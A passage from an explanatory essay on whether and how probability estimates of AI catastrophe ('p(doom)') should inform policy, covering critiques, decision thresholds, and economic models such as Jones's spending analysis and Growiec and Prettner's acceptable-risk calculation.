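Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against using the numbers, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to basing public policy on forecasts of AI catastrophe, though they accept that people can give probabilities to one-off events and don't mind researchers making such forecasts. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, disadvantages everyone who would have used those models and owes them a reason. An expert's estimate of 10% is a poor reason unless the expert can explain it.

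Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability estimate. A forecaster can point to similar past cases, but they think none are similar enough. A forecaster can use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. No such theory covers AI, because the main unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it. Or a forecaster can cite a good forecasting record, but nobody can score forecasts of extinction.

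They add that a track record might not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer separate sets of questions on all kinds of events, it would take about a hundred million questions to show reliably that the first has the better logarithmic score. The test could be far shorter if both answered the same questions, all about unlikely events. Among 1,000 events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 1%, about five should happen, but the second forecaster would give each a 1% chance and so predict ten. The harder problem is that someone who does well on 1,000 unlikely events of other kinds may still be wrong about AI.

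Scott Alexander defends the use of numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He imagines a team of experts who conclude that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. A space agency might act differently if "unlikely" meant 5% than if it meant 25%, so the team should say which it means. He also cites studies finding that people who often use probabilities are well calibrated. Those studies used questions whose answers became known, so they support giving numbers in general more than any particular number for AI. He accepts that people should hold estimates about AI more lightly than estimates about Mars.

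A government that ignores the numbers is still making a judgment about the risk. If it lets companies build ever more powerful AI, it is treating the risk as acceptable, and it owes an explanation to the people who would bear that risk. Marcus points out in *p(doom)* that nobody can estimate the chance that synthetic biology will kill us all, but that this is no reason to skip precautions.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. One of their readers replied that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, so the policies should work well in that case too. The reader also questioned their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim is also a forecast, and has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject.

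### What a listener learns from a number

Estimates stated in words can hide much larger differences than numerical ones. Wright (2026) reports in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believes there is a nonzero chance that AI will wipe out humanity but has "never known how to put an exact number on p(doom)". "Nonzero" could mean one in a million or 90%. Two people who call themselves "worried" could have estimates just as far apart.

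Liron Shapira, who asks his guests on Doom Debates for their p(doom), argues that even a rough answer is useful. If everyone's answer fell between 10% and 90%, he would consider arguing over 30% or 70% a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests either dispute the question or give a figure far below that range, such as 0.1%. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. Shapira thinks this gap largely explains why they favour different policies.

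People may still disagree about whether a given number is high. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. This is a good reason to say what a number implies for a particular decision.

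Wright also suspects that AI executives quote these numbers to make their technology seem powerful and to present themselves as the only people who can build it safely. But a warning without a number could serve the same purposes, so the suspicion is mainly a reason to examine the speaker's motives.

Tim Harford doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They had not considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even with a perfect forecast the company would not have known what to make. Harford thinks p(doom) may similarly distract people from asking how to regulate AI and prevent particular harms.

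Some people who are very worried about AI also dislike the term p(doom). They say it is vague, encourages people to count the same evidence twice, and makes disaster sound inevitable. A speaker can fix the first problem by stating the outcome and deadline, and reduce the second by giving an inside view separately. Defenders of the term add that "I'm worried about AI" is just as vague. Critics reply that the vagueness of "worried" is obvious, while two people may discuss "40%" for an hour before noticing that they mean different things. For example, Wright reports that Hubinger once put existential risk from AI at around 80%. Hubinger's ">10%" is compatible with that figure because it is a lower bound for a narrower outcome within ten years.

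The critics would rather ask what has changed someone's mind. Suppose a pessimist lowers his estimate from 99% to 90% after reading about a new alignment technique. His odds of doom have fallen from 99:1 to 9:1, so he considers the technique strong evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 11:1. Someone who hears only "90%" learns that he is pessimistic, but not that he has seen what he considers strong evidence of safety.

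### Estimates that depend on what people do

Of the three complaints, the one about fatalism matters most for policy. Suppose an official is confident that governments will slow AI development if it becomes dangerous, so she puts the risk at 2%. A colleague hears "2%", decides there is little to worry about, and votes against the slowdown that her estimate assumed. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. A company head who says no rival will ever slow down is also telling his rivals not to expect him to slow down.

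A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to show why a low probability of catastrophe doesn't mean that prevention is unnecessary. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the probability of an asteroid catastrophe would be about zero, but people would still need to deflect asteroids. Astronomers can avoid this confusion by estimating the risk without human action, but that is impossible for AI, which wouldn't exist without human action. The reader also shared Paul Christiano's doubt that anyone can clearly define a world without safety efforts, and concluded that probabilities are useless for AI risk.

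A decision only requires comparing the available options, so that conclusion goes too far. Two advisers might both put the risk at 10% and both give a proposed licensing law for advanced AI a 50% chance of passing.

| | Risk if the law passes | Risk if it fails | Overall risk | Reduction from the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 9% | 11% | 10% | 2 points |
| Second adviser | 2% | 18% | 10% | 16 points |

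A legislature that hears only "10%" can't tell that the second adviser expects the law to do eight times as much good, but the paired estimates show this. Each estimate should describe what would happen if the legislature made the corresponding choice, with companies and other governments responding as the adviser expects.

The overall figure is still useful to someone who can barely affect the outcome. A worker deciding how much to save for retirement should allow for the chance that the law fails, but the legislature should not, because it is choosing whether the law passes. Some people defend a single p(doom) by saying that their own actions could hardly change it. That is true of most individuals, but it is a poor defence when the audience is a government or the head of a leading AI company.

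### Ranges, sets and resilience

Many people give a range instead of a single figure. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, said that year that his estimate moved between 5% and 50%. A listener can't tell from a range alone whether it describes changing moods, different possible worlds, or a refusal to choose. If someone thinks she is equally likely to live in a world with a 5% risk or one with a 50% risk, her probability is the average, 27.5%. The range adds useful information about her reasons, but it doesn't replace the single figure.

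Someone who refuses to choose a single probability has what philosophers call an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities with no weights attached. For example, she might say that the evidence supports anything from 1% to 20% and nothing more exact. This avoids false precision, and she can still decide what to do if the same action is best at every probability in the set. If the best action varies across the set, she needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case.

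The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that imprecise credences can also lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose a person's credence in an event ranges from 1% to 20%. She is offered a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if the event happens, and another for $90 that pays $100 if it doesn't. The first could be worth as little as $1 and the second as little as $80, so she may refuse both, even though together they cost $95 and pay $100 whatever happens. She could avoid the mistake by considering the offers together, but people often face real decisions one at a time. Aryeh Englander, a graduate student whose research on estimating p(doom) Marcus describes, finds it unclear whether a point estimate, a distribution or an imprecise probability is best.

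Another option is to give one figure and its resilience, which is how far further evidence would be expected to move it. Most people would give heads a 50% chance on a fair coin, and also on a coin that has either two heads or two tails, if they don't know which. After one toss, their estimate for the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin but moves to 100% or 0% for the other. Alexander uses a similar example to argue that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much someone knows, which a listener can ask about.

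Ruth and Omar both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. A major study of AI systems will report next year. Ruth has followed the research for years and expects the study to change her estimate to 9% or 11%, with equal probability. Omar is new to the subject and expects it to change his to 2% or 18%, also with equal probability. In each case the two possible estimates average 10%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

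Suppose a precaution would remove the risk entirely, at a loss of 6 on a scale where the catastrophe is a loss of 100. If Ruth and Omar have to choose now, both should take it, because 6 is less than the expected loss of 10. If they can safely wait for the study, only Omar gains, because Ruth will take the precaution whatever the study finds. Omar will take it if his estimate rises to 18%, and go without it if his estimate falls to 2%, which leaves him an expected loss of 2. His average loss is then 4 instead of 6, so the study is worth 2 to him. If waiting a year would add more than two percentage points of risk, he should act now too.

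An estimate may hardly move only because the person holding it is dogmatic and ignores evidence, so its resilience should be judged by how far new evidence should move it. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how analysts express confidence, distinguish this from the quality of the existing evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of AI risk rest on poor evidence and that reasonable opinion about them varies widely. Someone could report all three in two sentences: "My estimate is about 10%, based mostly on judgement, and well-informed people say anything from 0.1% to 90%. I expect next year's evidence to move it by about eight percentage points."

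### When the number changes the choice

Englander recommends that people first work out the probabilities at which their decision would change, then make a rough estimate, and refine it only if it might be on the wrong side of one of those thresholds. If they would make the same choice at 10% and at 90%, they don't need to know which is closer to the truth.

A precaution is worth taking if

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost.

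Suppose the loss is 100 again. A modest policy, such as mandatory outside testing, costs 1 and removes half the risk. It is worth adopting when the probability is above 2%, because at 2% its expected benefit equals its cost (2% × 0.5 × 100 = 1). A drastic policy, such as a long halt to AI development, costs 15 and removes 90% of the risk. These costs and effects are invented. The table shows each policy's benefit minus its cost.

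| Probability of catastrophe | Modest policy | Drastic policy | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.95 | −14.91 | Neither |
| 5% | 1.5 | −10.5 | Modest |
| 10% | 4 | −6 | Modest |
| 50% | 24 | 30 | Drastic |

If only the modest policy is available, people who say 10% and 50% should both support it, so they don't need to argue about the number. People who say 0.1% and 5% should disagree. Adding the drastic policy creates a second threshold at 35%, so the difference between 10% and 50% matters too. Shapira's rough sorting of guests is therefore precise enough for only some decisions.

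A commenter on *Probabilities prioritization and Bayesian mindset* imagined a decision-maker who is told that a bill would cut the risk from 27.45% to 13.725%, and who just wants to halve the risk, whatever it is. Ignoring the starting figure makes sense if halving the risk takes few resources. If it takes many, the starting figure matters, because halving a 20% risk prevents 200 times as much expected harm as halving a 0.1% risk.

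The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. Gowers notes that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Some people also count everyone who might ever live. If this makes the loss a million times larger, the modest policy's threshold falls from 2% to 0.000002%, and almost any estimate justifies almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence justifies belief because the reward is infinite. They add that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would seem to justify drastic measures, so they object to using a number with so little basis.

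### How much should we spend? Charles Jones's analysis

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones leaves future generations out of his main calculation. He starts from the roughly $10 million value that US government agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

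His model asks what share of GDP people should spend before a single moment of danger. The main assumptions are:

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Time until the danger | 10 years |
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% |
| Share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove | Half |
| Effect of spending one full year's GDP | Removes half of the removable risk |
| Value of an average American's remaining life | $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption |

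With these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP if the starting risk is 0.5%, and zero if it is 0.1%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different inputs, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

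But the main result doesn't fit the paper's own value of a life. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost. The discrepancy seems to come from mismatched units. The model measures income in decades' worth of GDP and values a life at 180 of those units, but $10 million is about 180 years of consumption, or 18 decades.

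Correcting this makes each result apply to a risk ten times as large. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP for a starting risk of 10%, 8.3% for 5%, and zero for 1%. Spending is worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. If people also value one future generation in the way Jones suggests, they should spend about 5% of GDP even at a 1% risk. So the decision depends more on whose estimate is right than the original results imply. The AI researchers' median of 5% would justify spending trillions of dollars if the risk fell within the decade, while the superforecasters' 0.38% would justify no spending under the same assumptions.

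It also depends on what the money achieves. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction each dollar buys, and worried that spending $100 billion a year could make matters worse. People in the field already accuse each other of increasing the danger with badly planned projects. Jones's assumption could also understate what small programmes achieve. It implies that spending 1% of one year's GDP, or $850 per person, removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. If well-chosen projects removed 10% of the removable risk, the benefit would be $5,000 per person even at a starting risk of 1%. Better evidence about which projects work could therefore matter more than a better estimate of p(doom).

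### How much risk would be acceptable?

Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also asks whether people should build it at all. In their main scenario, transformative AI raises economic growth to 30% a year but may kill everyone at the moment it takes over. They find that people should build it only if that risk is below 0.28%. The limit is so low partly because extra money matters less as people get richer, while they would lose everything in an extinction. If nobody can stop AI development, they find that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the danger, even under very low estimates of the risk, such as those of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun.

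The acceptable risk could be much higher if AI also saves lives. In an earlier paper, Jones found that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI lowered death rates as well as raising incomes. So people who agree on p(doom) can still disagree about whether to build AI because they expect different benefits from it.

Regulators already limit the risk from other dangerous technologies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one accident per 10,000 years of operation, or about 0.1% per decade for each reactor, and such an accident need not kill anyone. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, also about 0.1% per decade, as intolerable for members of the public. Hubinger's lower bound of 10% per decade is about 100 times that limit, and the risk would apply to everyone on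 Earth at once.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe as engineers calculate a reactor's. Neither an AI company nor its critics could show whether it had met a limit of 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who wants to restrict AI to justify their estimate first, whereas nuclear regulators require the company to show that its reactor is safe before it can operate. Without a reliable calculation, the choice between these two rules may affect what a government does more than any stated p(doom).
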